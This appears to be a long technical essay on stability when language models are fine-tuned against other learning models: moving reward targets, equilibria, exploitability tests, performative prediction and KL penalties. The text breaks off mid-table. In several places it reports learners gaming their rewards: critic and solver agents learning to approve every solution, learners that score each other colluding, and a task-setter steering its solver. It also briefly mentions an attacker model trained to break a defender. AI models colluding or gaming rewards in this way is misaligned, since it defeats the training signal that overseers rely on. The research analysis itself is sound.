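# Moving reward targets in multi-agent fine-tuning and their stability

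## What is a moving reward target, and how would we know it is stable?

Fine-tuning means training a language model further after it has learned from a large body of text. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the model answers a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible output.

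Most recipes also charge the policy for drifting. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. If π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) is the reference's probability for the same answer, the policy trains on

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the price of drift. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so practitioners call the charge a KL penalty. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, both apply it token by token to models that train together.

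Writing the reward for an answer y as r(y) assumes that y earns the same reward at the end of training as at the start. This assumption often fails when another model is training at the same time. If φ is the other model's parameters, the reward is r(y; φ), which is a moving reward target because any update to φ can change what y earns.

### One answer, two rewards

In the system that Xue and colleagues built, for example, one model writes a solution, another looks for faults in it and writes a critique, and a scoring step gives the pair a mark from 1 to 3. The solver's reward is (mark − 1)/2 and the critic's is one minus that, so whatever one gains the other loses.

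As an example with invented numbers, suppose the solver can give either a bold answer with a hidden error or a cautious answer that always gets the middle mark. The bold answer gets a 1 if the critic finds the error and a 3 if it doesn't. The critic finds the error 20% of the time at first and 70% of the time after an update.

| Solver's answer | Average reward before the critic's update | Average reward after |
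|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bold answer is the same text in both columns. A solver that gives it 60% of the time averages 0.68 before the update and 0.38 after, though none of the solver's own parameters have changed. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that the expected return of an unchanged policy can shift whenever another agent updates. In this example, the direction of training has also reversed, so updates now push the solver away from bold answers instead of towards them.

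A KL penalty makes the swing smaller. If the reference policy picks each answer half the time and β = 0.5, the best penalised policy gives the bold answer about 65% of the time before the critic's update and 40% after. Without the penalty, the best policy would go from always giving the bold answer to never giving it. But the penalty only keeps the solver close to the fixed reference policy and does not stop the critic from changing.

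Researchers on multi-agent learning call this non-stationarity, and it breaks the convergence proofs for single-agent reinforcement learning, which assume an environment with fixed rules. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a review of the theory, notes that a learner that ignores the problem may therefore never converge, though such learners often do well enough in practice. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) found five responses to the problem among existing algorithms: ignore it, forget old experience, prepare for a particular class of opponent, model the opponent, or model the opponent's reasoning about the learner. Xue and colleagues' agents ignore it, since each one updates on its own rewards with an ordinary single-agent algorithm.

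Language models face moving reward targets in five main arrangements. Two rivals may answer the same prompt, each earning reward when a judge prefers its answer. A grader may score a policy's answers while the grader itself is still being trained. A task-setter may write problems for a solver and earn the most reward when the solver gets some but not all of them right. An attacker may search for inputs that make a defender misbehave, as in the system trained at OpenAI and described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). Teammates may share a reward for joint work, so that updating them one after another "create[s] a moving target for optimization" (*TeamTR*, 2026).

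Rewards also change for two other reasons, neither of which is a moving target in this sense. The first is noise. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a study of simulated predator and prey robots, points out that random starting positions are not adversarial, so averaging over repeated trials mostly removes their effect. Averaging does not help against an opponent that has learned. A thousand samples taken before the critic's update would give the solver a very precise estimate of 0.8 for the bold answer's reward, but that estimate would be wrong after the update. Unlike noise, a moving target also changes in response to the learner. The critic got better at finding hidden errors because the solver kept supplying them.

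The other is a planned schedule. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report, describes a model that learns to split work among helper copies of itself. Early in training it earns bonuses for launching helpers and for helpers that finish, and the developers shrink both bonuses to zero as training goes on. The reward for the same behaviour changes, but on a timetable with a known end. The developers avoided a truly moving target by freezing the helpers, because they expected training both roles at once to be unstable and to blur which role deserved the credit. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) gives a drawback of freezing as a reason to train both roles together. If an updated model later fills the helpers' role as well, the directing model will have practised with helpers that are no longer in use.

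### What settling would mean

A best response is the policy that earns the most against the other learners' current policies. In the table, the solver's best response is the bold answer against the weak critic and the cautious answer against the strong one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no learner can earn more by changing only its own. Here, that means the solver is always cautious and the critic would catch at least half of any hidden errors. This equilibrium is fragile because, with no errors to find, the critic earns 0.5 whatever its skill, so its reward does nothing to maintain that skill. If the critic's skill falls below one half, the solver returns to bold answers.

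A safety guarantee can depend on whether a run has reached equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at the Nash equilibrium of their attack game gives a safe response to every prompt, as judged by the reward model and assuming that a bare refusal scores zero. The proof covers only the exact equilibrium, which they say is hard to reach in practice.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player, the leader, commits first, knowing that the other, the follower, will best-respond. Committing first can benefit the leader. In the game below, each cell gives the leader's reward and then the follower's.

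| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader does better with up whatever the follower does, so the follower responds with left and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to down, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. In training, a learner acts as the leader when its updates account for how the other learner will adapt.

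Regret measures how much worse a learner did over a whole run than the best single fixed choice would have done in hindsight. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors ten times each, and a win scores one point and a loss minus one. Any fixed move would have scored zero, so a learner that finished on minus ten has a regret of 10, or a third of a point per round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero as the run gets longer.

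Low regret is measured over the whole run, so it may be weak evidence about the final model. For example, a run's saved checkpoints might play only rock, then only paper, then only scissors, in a repeating cycle. The last iterate, meaning the final model, loses every game to a player who knows the counter. A mixture that draws a checkpoint at random for each game plays all three moves equally often, which is the equilibrium. Anyone who ships the final checkpoint should want to know whether a convergence theorem applies to the last iterate or to the mixture.

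Over a long run, the learners may settle, so that further retraining returns the same models, which one branch of the theory calls a performatively stable point. They may settle somewhere poor, where neither can improve by small steps. They may cycle, dropping strategies and rediscovering them, as learners with opposed goals typically do. Their motion may also be chaotic, never repeating, with two runs from almost identical starting points ending up in unrelated places. Learners that score each other can collapse into an agreement that rewards them all but accomplishes nothing. One learner may also steer the other. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a clever enough task-setter has strategies that maximise its own reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

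### Why the training curve cannot tell them apart

When the reward depends on an opponent that is also learning, reward over time is a poor test of stability, because the curve compares models from different moments against different opponents. A win rate that stays near 50% is equally consistent with two learners improving at the same pace and with two learners cycling through the same strategies.

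In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) studied the circular case in a game where the right answer is known. They evolved two populations of 20 rock–paper–scissors players for 256 generations, always breeding from the players that did best against the current opposition. After roughly 40 generations, the populations were back where they had started. They call plots of this kind of relative score "effectively meaningless" as a record of progress.

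The language-model results from Xue and colleagues also give reason to distrust reward curves. In their full system, the solver's and critic's rewards sum to one by construction, so the average over both roles has to be 0.5 however good or bad the agents are. Xue and colleagues nonetheless read an average reward of around 0.5 as a sign of stable training. Better evidence for the system is that the trained model, answering alone, beat the untrained one on all seven outside benchmarks, by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. The team also tried two altered versions. Without the critique step, reward began near 0.8 and fell as the agents became harsher judges. Without the separate scoring step, it also began near 0.8 but climbed towards the maximum of 1.0, because the agents had learned to approve every solution. Both versions, including the one whose reward rose, ended up worse than the model before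 training.

### Tests that can

One remedy is to save copies of each learner during training and play every copy against every saved opponent. In the table of results, steady progress appears as a smooth gradient, with later models beating older opponents by wider margins. Regular cycling produces diagonal bands, because a model beats its recent opponents and loses to those from part of a cycle ago. This directly tests what *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) identifies as the hidden assumption of self-play (training against oneself), namely that beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones.

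Wallace and colleagues used the method on their attacker. The attacker's success rate in training rose and fell as defenders patched each trick, which would also fit an attacker that was forgetting old tricks and finding them again. But when tested against frozen checkpoints, later attackers were almost uniformly better at breaking every version of the defender. I take that as good evidence against simple cycling on the attacker's side.

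The matrix is often harder to read than this. Of 22 published examples that Cartlidge and Bullock collected, 8 showed progress, 4 showed none, and 10 were an irregular patchwork, and none had the textbook bands. In their own experiments, either irregular cycling or random drift could produce the patchwork, and the picture alone was not enough to tell which. Sampling error adds to the difficulty. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains players of simulated badminton, uses 200 rallies per cell, which leaves an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way near a 50% win rate. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 2,400 rallies. Testing against old opponents from the same run measures progress only against that run's own history. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* recommends adding opponents from independent runs, which may have found strategies that this run never met.

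A stricter test is to freeze the policy and train a new opponent to beat it. The new opponent faces a fixed target, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Exploitability is how much more such an opponent can gain than it would at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability is one point per game for a player who always plays rock and zero for one who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability.

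An agent can lose far more to an opponent built to exploit it than it loses in ordinary head-to-head play. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play Leduc, a toy version of poker. It lost 0.72 per game to a strong opponent that was not targeting it. A perfect exploiter would have won about 2.39 per game from it, slightly more than from a player choosing moves at random. Their learned exploiter won 93% of that maximum.

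In large games nobody can compute the perfect exploiter, so the test gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that an exploiter's winnings against its Liar's Poker agent fell to about 0.25 units per round at later checkpoints. The agent may have become harder to exploit, or the exploiter may have been too weak to find its remaining flaws. Timbers and colleagues also point out that a strong chess player who always loses to one sequence of moves and a player who always resigns are both maximally exploitable. It therefore helps to record how much training the exploit took. Teammates have nobody to exploit, so the equivalent check is to retrain one member with the rest frozen and see whether the shared score still rises.

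Even a perfect result on that check can be worthless. The agents that approved everything had a reward of 1.0, so none of them could gain by changing alone. They had reached a Nash equilibrium that was perfectly stable as far as their rewards went. Benchmark questions with known answers, which were outside the loop, exposed the problem because no agent could raise its score on them through persuasion.

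It matters how independent the measure is of the models being trained. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and rank proof checkers as the most reliable signal, followed by running the code, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. They find that demonstrated improvement roughly follows that order, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. They also warn that a generator and a judge with the same weights tend to share their mistakes, so a "held-out" judge built from the same model is a poor independent check. Even a good external score doesn't establish stability, because a benchmark average can rise for hundreds of steps while the models are still adapting to each other's changes.

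## When does repeated retraining against a responding world settle?

Some models change the data they are later judged on. When a bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for such cases with a single learner. Everything that responds to the learner, including other models, counts as the world. This makes it the simplest setting for asking whether training settles.

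Let θ stand for the model's parameters and z for a data point. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the model's penalty on z, and a learner that earns rewards can treat minus the reward as its loss. The distribution map D takes a model θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once θ is in use. Retraining fits a new model, G(θ), to the data that the current model brought about:

G(θ) = the θ′ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ′) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

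A model θₛ is performatively stable if retraining returns it unchanged, so that G(θₛ) = θₛ. A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it does best once its own effect on the data counts:

θₒ = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

The first formula evaluates every candidate θ′ on the same data, while the second evaluates each candidate on the data it would bring about. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, and an optimal one to a Stackelberg equilibrium with the learner as leader.

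Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. To put invented numbers into their formula, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening after a forecast of 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is about 77%, because the event then happens about 77% of the time. The optimal forecast is 90%, even though the event then happens only 80% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable forecast, because an event closer to certainty is easier to predict.

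Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these two routes to a low loss "learning" and "steering" in their survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with the original paper. Retraining uses only learning, so if the event happened 80% of the time in the data, it will replace the 90% forecast with 80%. Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a trainer can test for stability with data from the one model in use, but certifying an optimal model requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model.

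### Why weak feedback settles

The convergence theorem uses three constants. Sensitivity, ε, is a bound on how far the data distribution shifts when the model changes by one unit. We measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Smoothness, β, is a bound on how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, is the least upward curvature in the loss, so the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The KL coefficient is also usually written β, so we write it as τ from here on.

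The proof starts with two models, θ and φ, and retraining from them gives G(θ) and G(φ). The proof then uses the slope of the average loss on the data from θ, measured at G(φ).

- That slope is zero at G(θ), which is the minimum for those data. By strong convexity, it is therefore at least γ × |G(θ) − G(φ)| at G(φ).
- On the data from φ, the slope at G(φ) is zero. Swapping in the data from θ moves the data by at most ε × |θ − φ|, which changes the slope by at most εβ × |θ − φ|.

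The first bound cannot exceed the second, so

|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ (εβ/γ) × |θ − φ|

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining any two different models brings them closer together. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, so each round multiplies another model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while moving neither. With a ratio of 0.5, the distance falls at least a thousandfold in ten rounds, but with a ratio of 0.9 this can take about 66 rounds.

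As a simple example, suppose we are estimating an average, and publishing an estimate θ moves the true average to 1 + εθ. Under squared error the best estimate is the average of the data, so retraining gives θ′ = 1 + εθ. Here β/γ is 1, so the condition is that ε lies between −1 and 1. Predictions are self-fulfilling if ε is positive, as when a recommender promotes the videos it predicts people will watch, and self-defeating if ε is negative, as when a forecast of light traffic draws drivers to the road.

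| ε | Estimates, starting from 0 | Stable point, 1/(1 − ε) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | Settles |
| −0.9 | 0, 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 | 0.526 | Damped swings |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.368 | −5 | Runaway |
| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488 | 0.455 | Growing swings |

All four cases have a stable point, but retraining moves away from it in the last two. Moving only halfway to the new estimate each time stops the growing swings. With ε = −1.2, the estimates are then 0, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, the last of which matches the stable point to three decimal places. Half steps only slow the runaway case, because a step of any size moves the estimate away from the stable point at −5.

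### When no stable model exists, or nobody can find it

The theorem assumes that a small change in the model makes only a small change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails and retraining never settles. A model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining changes the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No prediction is stable, because the outcome is always on the other side of the threshold. The optimal prediction is one half, with a squared error of 0.25, but retraining from there gives 0.

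Thresholds like this are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in a prediction near the cutoff decides whether a student gets help, and so abruptly changes the student's real chance of graduating.

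If the world responds to predictions without jumps, and the predictions stay within a bounded range, a stable point must exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell an argument that Herbert Simon made in the 1950s. On a square plot of outcome against prediction, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the prediction comes true. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version for models with many parameters and convex losses.

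A stable model may exist but be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a small margin, which shrinks as the required accuracy increases. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find, and "complete" problems are among the hardest in the class. The best-known problem in PPAD is computing a Nash equilibrium, as Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*. An efficient algorithm for finding stable models would therefore also give an efficient way to find Nash equilibria in general games, which few researchers expect to be possible.

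Even simple-looking cases can be hard. One is the averaging example with many quantities, where each estimate must stay between 0 and 1 and the averages depend linearly on all the estimates. With a single quantity, one line of algebra gives the answer. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that a method which can only deploy models and retrain on the results may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A trainer could add a penalty that raises γ until the ratio drops below 1, but they warn that this can remove the equilibria worth finding. These are all worst-case results, so they rule out a general method but leave open how hard a typical fine-tuning run is.

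### Why a mixture can be stable when no single model is

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the learner randomise. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the pooled data the mixture produces. They prove that if a no-regret learner picks the models, an even mixture of all of them approaches stability for any distribution map, even one with jumps.

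Not every mixture of predictions works. In the threshold example, plain retraining produces a half-and-half mixture of 0 and 1. Each prediction is off by 1, so the average loss is 1, while a fixed prediction of one half would have had a loss of only 0.25 on the same data. If the learner instead trains on all the outcomes so far, not just the latest, it starts at 0 and then predicts 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. The mixture's average loss falls towards 0.25, which no fixed prediction can beat on the pooled data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes a related effect in models trained repeatedly on generated data, where training can degenerate and fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise it.

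The proof is short. In round t the learner chooses θₜ using past data only, deploys it, and sees a data point zₜ drawn from D(θₜ). Let θ* be any fixed rival. Define two versions of the learner's disadvantage in that round:

- the realised gap, gₜ = ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ*)
- the expected gap, ḡₜ, which is the average of the same difference over all the data that D(θₜ) could have produced

The mixture's disadvantage against θ* is the average of ḡₜ over the T rounds, which splits into two parts:

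average of ḡₜ = average of gₜ + average of (ḡₜ − gₜ)

The first part is at most the learner's regret divided by T, by the definition of regret. Because the data depend on θₜ, the regret bound must hold even when an adversary picks each round's loss after seeing θₜ. Standard no-regret algorithms have such bounds. The second part is sampling noise. The learner fixed θₜ before zₜ appeared, so the expected value of gₜ, given everything up to that point, is ḡₜ. The running total of their differences is therefore a martingale, and its expected value is zero. In expectation, the mixture does worse than any fixed rival by at most regret/T, which goes to zero.

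Unlike the contraction argument, this proof doesn't rely on comparing the data from one model with the data from another, so it holds no matter how sharply the world responds.

The guarantee covers only the mixture, so a developer training a language model would have to deploy the mixture instead of the final checkpoint. In the threshold example, no member of the mixture is stable alone. The guarantee also assumes that the world responds to the particular model drawn, so it does not cover an attacker who knows the mixture but has to act before the draw.

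Finding the mixture can also take many deployments. For online gradient descent on a convex loss, the gap after T deployments is at most 1.5GR/√T, where G is the largest slope and R is the width of the parameter space. If both equal 1, bringing the gap down to 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments, or about 340 with strong convexity (γ = 1). A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives an algorithm whose number of deployments grows only with d × log(1/gap), up to smaller factors, where d is the number of parameters. This greatly reduces deployments for a small model that needs high accuracy, but helps little when d runs to billions. Farina and Perdomo also show that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of a mixture that meets a slightly stricter definition of stability gives a single stable model, so randomising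 is essential only where feedback is strong.

The most serious gap is convexity. The theorem applies to any no-regret learner, but the regret bounds that Farina and Perdomo use with it are for convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The theorem therefore does not show that ordinary fine-tuning has low regret. The basic framework also assumes that the world has no memory, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. A critic that has learned to spot a certain error violates this assumption. Farina and Perdomo extend their proof to that case, but the extension guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better on the data that appeared in the past run. It does not guarantee a mixture that would remain stable if someone deployed it again.

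### A stable model can be the worst one

A stable model can be a poor one, even when retraining reliably converges to it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable model has the highest loss. As a simple numerical example, let the model θ lie between −1 and 1, let the data respond as z = 0.75θ, and let the loss be θ²/2 − θz. Here εβ/γ is 0.75, so convergence is guaranteed. Retraining gives θ′ = 0.75θ, so a learner that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually converges to 0.

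Each of these moves lowers the loss on the current data but raises it once the data respond. For example, switching from θ = 1 to 0.75 lowers the loss from −0.25 to −0.28 on the data that θ = 1 produces, but the loss rises to −0.14 after the data have responded to the new model. With this response included, the loss is −0.25θ², so the learner started at one of the two best models and is moving toward the worst, θ = 0.

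Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss depends only weakly on the data. Miller and colleagues argue that the bound on this distance is often too loose to be informative. In their example, the bound is larger than the distance between the worst model and the best.

### Why maximising reward breaks the condition

For a policy trained on reward, output probabilities are a more natural measure of change than weights, since two networks with different weights can behave identically. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) similarly makes the data depend on a network's predictions rather than its parameters. But using probabilities creates a new problem, because average reward, the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all answers y, is linear in them. It therefore has no curvature, so γ is zero and εβ/γ is infinite.

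Perdomo and colleagues show that plain retraining can fail to settle even when the data respond only weakly to the model. Suppose the loss is θz, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data respond as z = εθ for any ε > 0. Retraining on the data produced by a positive θ gives −1, and retraining on the data produced by a negative θ gives 1, so the learner alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a matching result for reinforcement learning on language models. The highest achievable average reward changes smoothly as the reward function changes, but the policy that achieves it can jump. If two answers tie for best, raising the reward of one by any amount makes it the only best answer. Choosing evenly among m tied answers doesn't remove the jump, because a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability still has to move at once. Xu argues that ties are common in reasoning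 tasks, where many chains of steps reach the same correct answer.

The same kind of jump can occur in the responding world if it contains another reward maximiser, because a small change in the first policy can flip the second one's best response. The distribution map is then discontinuous, as in the threshold example, so it has no finite sensitivity ε.

A KL penalty restores some curvature, and so does an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives the best policy under a KL penalty: in this 2026 paper, each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ), where π₀ is the reference policy and τ the coefficient. For two answers, A and B, and a reference that picks each half the time, the probability of A is

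1 / (1 + exp(−gap/τ))

where the gap is A's reward minus B's. An entropy bonus gives the same formula. Suppose that an update elsewhere moves the gap from −0.1 to +0.1.

| Coefficient τ | Probability of A at gap −0.1 | Probability of A at gap +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| 0.04 | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

With an entropy coefficient (τ) of 1, the policy barely moves. With 0.01, it still changes smoothly but switches almost completely from one answer to the other. Xu proves a general limit on how far the policy can move under an entropy bonus. For a single choice like this one, the limit is the largest change in any answer's reward divided by 2τ. If A's reward rises by 0.1 and B's falls by 0.1, the limit is 5 percentage points at τ = 1, almost exactly the change shown in the table. At τ = 0.01 the limit is 500 points, which has no effect because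 a probability can't change by more than 100.

The coefficient also determines whether a feedback loop settles. Suppose the world comes to favour whichever answer is rarer, so that the gap falls linearly from +0.1 when the policy never gives A to −0.1 when it always does. An even split is then stable at any positive τ, in the sense that retraining leaves it unchanged. Close to an even split, each full retraining multiplies the policy's distance from it by −0.05/τ, so the loop settles only if τ is above 0.05. At τ = 1, the distance shrinks twentyfold per round. At τ = 0.04, the policy eventually alternates between giving A about 14% and 86% of the time, and at τ = 0.01, between almost never and almost always.

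Coefficients large enough to guarantee stability may be too large for useful training. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of training for mathematical reasoning, treats 0.04 as strong regularisation. That setting delayed the collapse of training but held accuracy well below that of the paper's own method, because the policy stayed too close to the base model. *ARMOR* (2026) uses a coefficient of 1 only as a stress test, and finds that it penalises all departures from the reference alike. These values don't carry over directly to the example, because the reward gap matters relative to τ, and reward scales differ between training recipes.

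Real training also moves towards the new optimum in small steps instead of jumping there, which helps it settle when feedback is self-defeating. In the loop above, a policy that moves only a quarter of the way each round settles even at τ = 0.01. If feedback rewards the more common answer instead, small steps only delay the outcome. At τ = 0.01, any slight lead for one answer still grows until the policy gives almost nothing else.

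## What changes when several learners respond to one another?

A second model in training is more than a feature of the world that the first one responds to, because it is also responding to the first. Suppose two models retrain at the same time, and let x and y measure how far each one is from a joint resting point. In each round, both retrain fully against the other's latest version:

x′ = ay and y′ = bx

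Here a is how strongly the first learner responds to the second, and b is how strongly the second responds to the first. After two rounds the first learner is at a × y′, which equals ab × x, and the second is at ab × y. The pair therefore settles only if ab is between −1 and 1.

| a | b | ab | (x, y), starting from (1, 1) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | (2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.02), (0.04, 0.04) | Settles |
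| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | (2, 0.6), (1.2, 1.2), (2.4, 0.72), (1.44, 1.44) | Runaway |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) | Repeats every four rounds |

If we freeze one learner, the other moves once and stops, whatever its coefficient. All three pairs would therefore pass a test that trains each learner against a frozen partner, although only one pair settles when both learners train.

When learners respond to their own effect on the data as well as to one another, each can be stable alone but unstable together. Suppose two learners, x and y, update each round to x′ = 0.6x + 0.6y and y′ = 0.6x + 0.6y. If one is held fixed, the other settles, because each round multiplies its distance from its resting point by 0.6. If both update, starting from (1, 1), both go to 1.2, then 1.44, and keep growing. If the second learner's response to the first changes sign, so that y′ = −0.6x + 0.6y,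 the pair spirals inwards and its distance from the joint resting point falls by about 15% per round.

As with a single learner, smaller steps can stop swings from growing but can only slow a runaway. With a = 2 and b = −2, the pair spirals outwards if each learner retrains fully in each round, but settles if each moves less than 40% of the way to its new optimum.

The product rule also means that a strong KL penalty on one learner can stabilize a pair even if the other's penalty is weak. In the earlier feedback loop with two answers, a policy with KL coefficient τ responded with a strength of 0.05/τ near an even split. If two such policies responded to each other and both had a coefficient of 0.01, each would have a response strength of 5, and the product of 25 would make the pair unstable. Raising one policy's coefficient to 0.5 lowers its response strength to 0.1, so the product falls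 to 0.5 and the pair settles.

### A condition for any number of players

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the retraining theorem to n players. Each player has its own loss and its own data, but the data can depend on everyone's models. For example, when several navigation apps forecast travel times, traffic depends on how drivers respond to all the forecasts. A set of models is performatively stable if each model is the best one for the data that the whole set produces. Such a set may not be a Nash equilibrium, because a player might do better by switching to a model that shifts its own data. The two concepts coincide when each player's data depend only on the other players' models, as in the table above.

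For player i, let qᵢ be the ratio εβ/γ from the single-learner theorem, where ε now measures how far the player's data move when the whole set of models changes by one unit. If each player's loss depends only on its own model and its own data, the condition is

√(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²) < 1

When this holds, there is exactly one stable set of models, and repeated retraining converges to it. The proof starts from two sets of models a distance D apart. By the single-learner argument, retraining from each gives player i two new models at most qᵢ × D apart. Combining the players' distances by Pythagoras's theorem gives a total distance of at most D times the root above, so each round shrinks the distance. Narang and colleagues also show that small, noisy gradient steps approach the stable set under a similar condition, up to an error that depends on the noise.

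If every player has a ratio of 0.4, the root is 0.4 × √n. The condition therefore holds for six players, where the root is 0.98, but fails for seven, where it is 1.06. Even six players may settle slowly. A single learner with a ratio of 0.4 gets a thousand times closer to its stable point in eight rounds, but six players are only guaranteed to get that much closer within about 340 rounds.

Whether seven players with ratios of 0.4 settle depends on who responds to whom. If each responds equally to all seven, a shared error grows by about 6% per round. If they form a ring in which each responds only to the next player, with strength 0.4, every error shrinks by 60% per round, however many players there are.

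The pair with a = 2 and b = 0.1 also shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The root is about 2.0, so the pair fails the condition, yet it settles because ab is 0.2. It fails because the models first move apart, from a distance of 1.41 to 2.00, while the proof requires every round to bring them closer. The result also depends on the units. If we measure x in units 4.5 times as large, a falls to 0.44, b rises to 0.45, and the root becomes 0.63, which passes. A team that estimated these ratios for a training run could treat a pass as reassurance, but a fail would be weak evidence of instability.

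### From overcorrection to chaos

The linear examples can diverge, but probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study how bounded learners behave. Their agents all predict the same outcome, as hedge funds do when they forecast a price that their own trades will move. Each agent's prediction is a weighted sum of features of the data, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The outcome moves against the predictions, and it moves further against agents with more influence, such as funds with more capital. We write L for the agents' total influence.

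In each round, an agent computes the slope of its squared error with respect to each weight. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η × slope), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Maximising reward under a KL penalty towards the policy's own latest version gives the same kind of update, with 1/τ as the learning rate, where τ is the strength of the penalty.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed amount of influence and under some technical conditions, the agents converge to a single stable point if their learning rates are small enough. In this model, the stable point is also optimal. But they also prove that for any fixed learning rate, however small, there are settings with just two features in which the agents' behavior becomes chaotic once L passes a threshold, which the paper calls the carrying capacity.

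Chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. It also means that, for every possible length, some starting point leads to a repeating cycle of that length.

The proof gives all the agents the same starting model and learning rate, so they stay identical and one number describes them all. If p is the weight on the first of the two features, the update is

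p′ = p / ( p + (1 − p) × exp(u(p − v)) )

where v is the stable value and u is how sharply the agents correct an error. Near the stable value, each round multiplies a small error by 1 − u × v × (1 − v). The agents can therefore settle there only if u × v × (1 − v) is below 2. Above that, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix.

In the paper's simulations, v is 0.7 and u is 20η(1 + L), so the limit on u is about 9.5. The runs start from p = 0.2 and last 100 rounds. With L = 14 and η = 0.05, both the weight and the prediction error moved chaotically, while runs with small enough learning rates converged. The pattern was the same when the agents estimated their slopes from small random samples. Putting L = 14 into the formula gives these paths:

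| Learning rate η | Steepness u | First values of p | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.20, 0.53, 0.65, 0.68, 0.69 | Settles at 0.7 |
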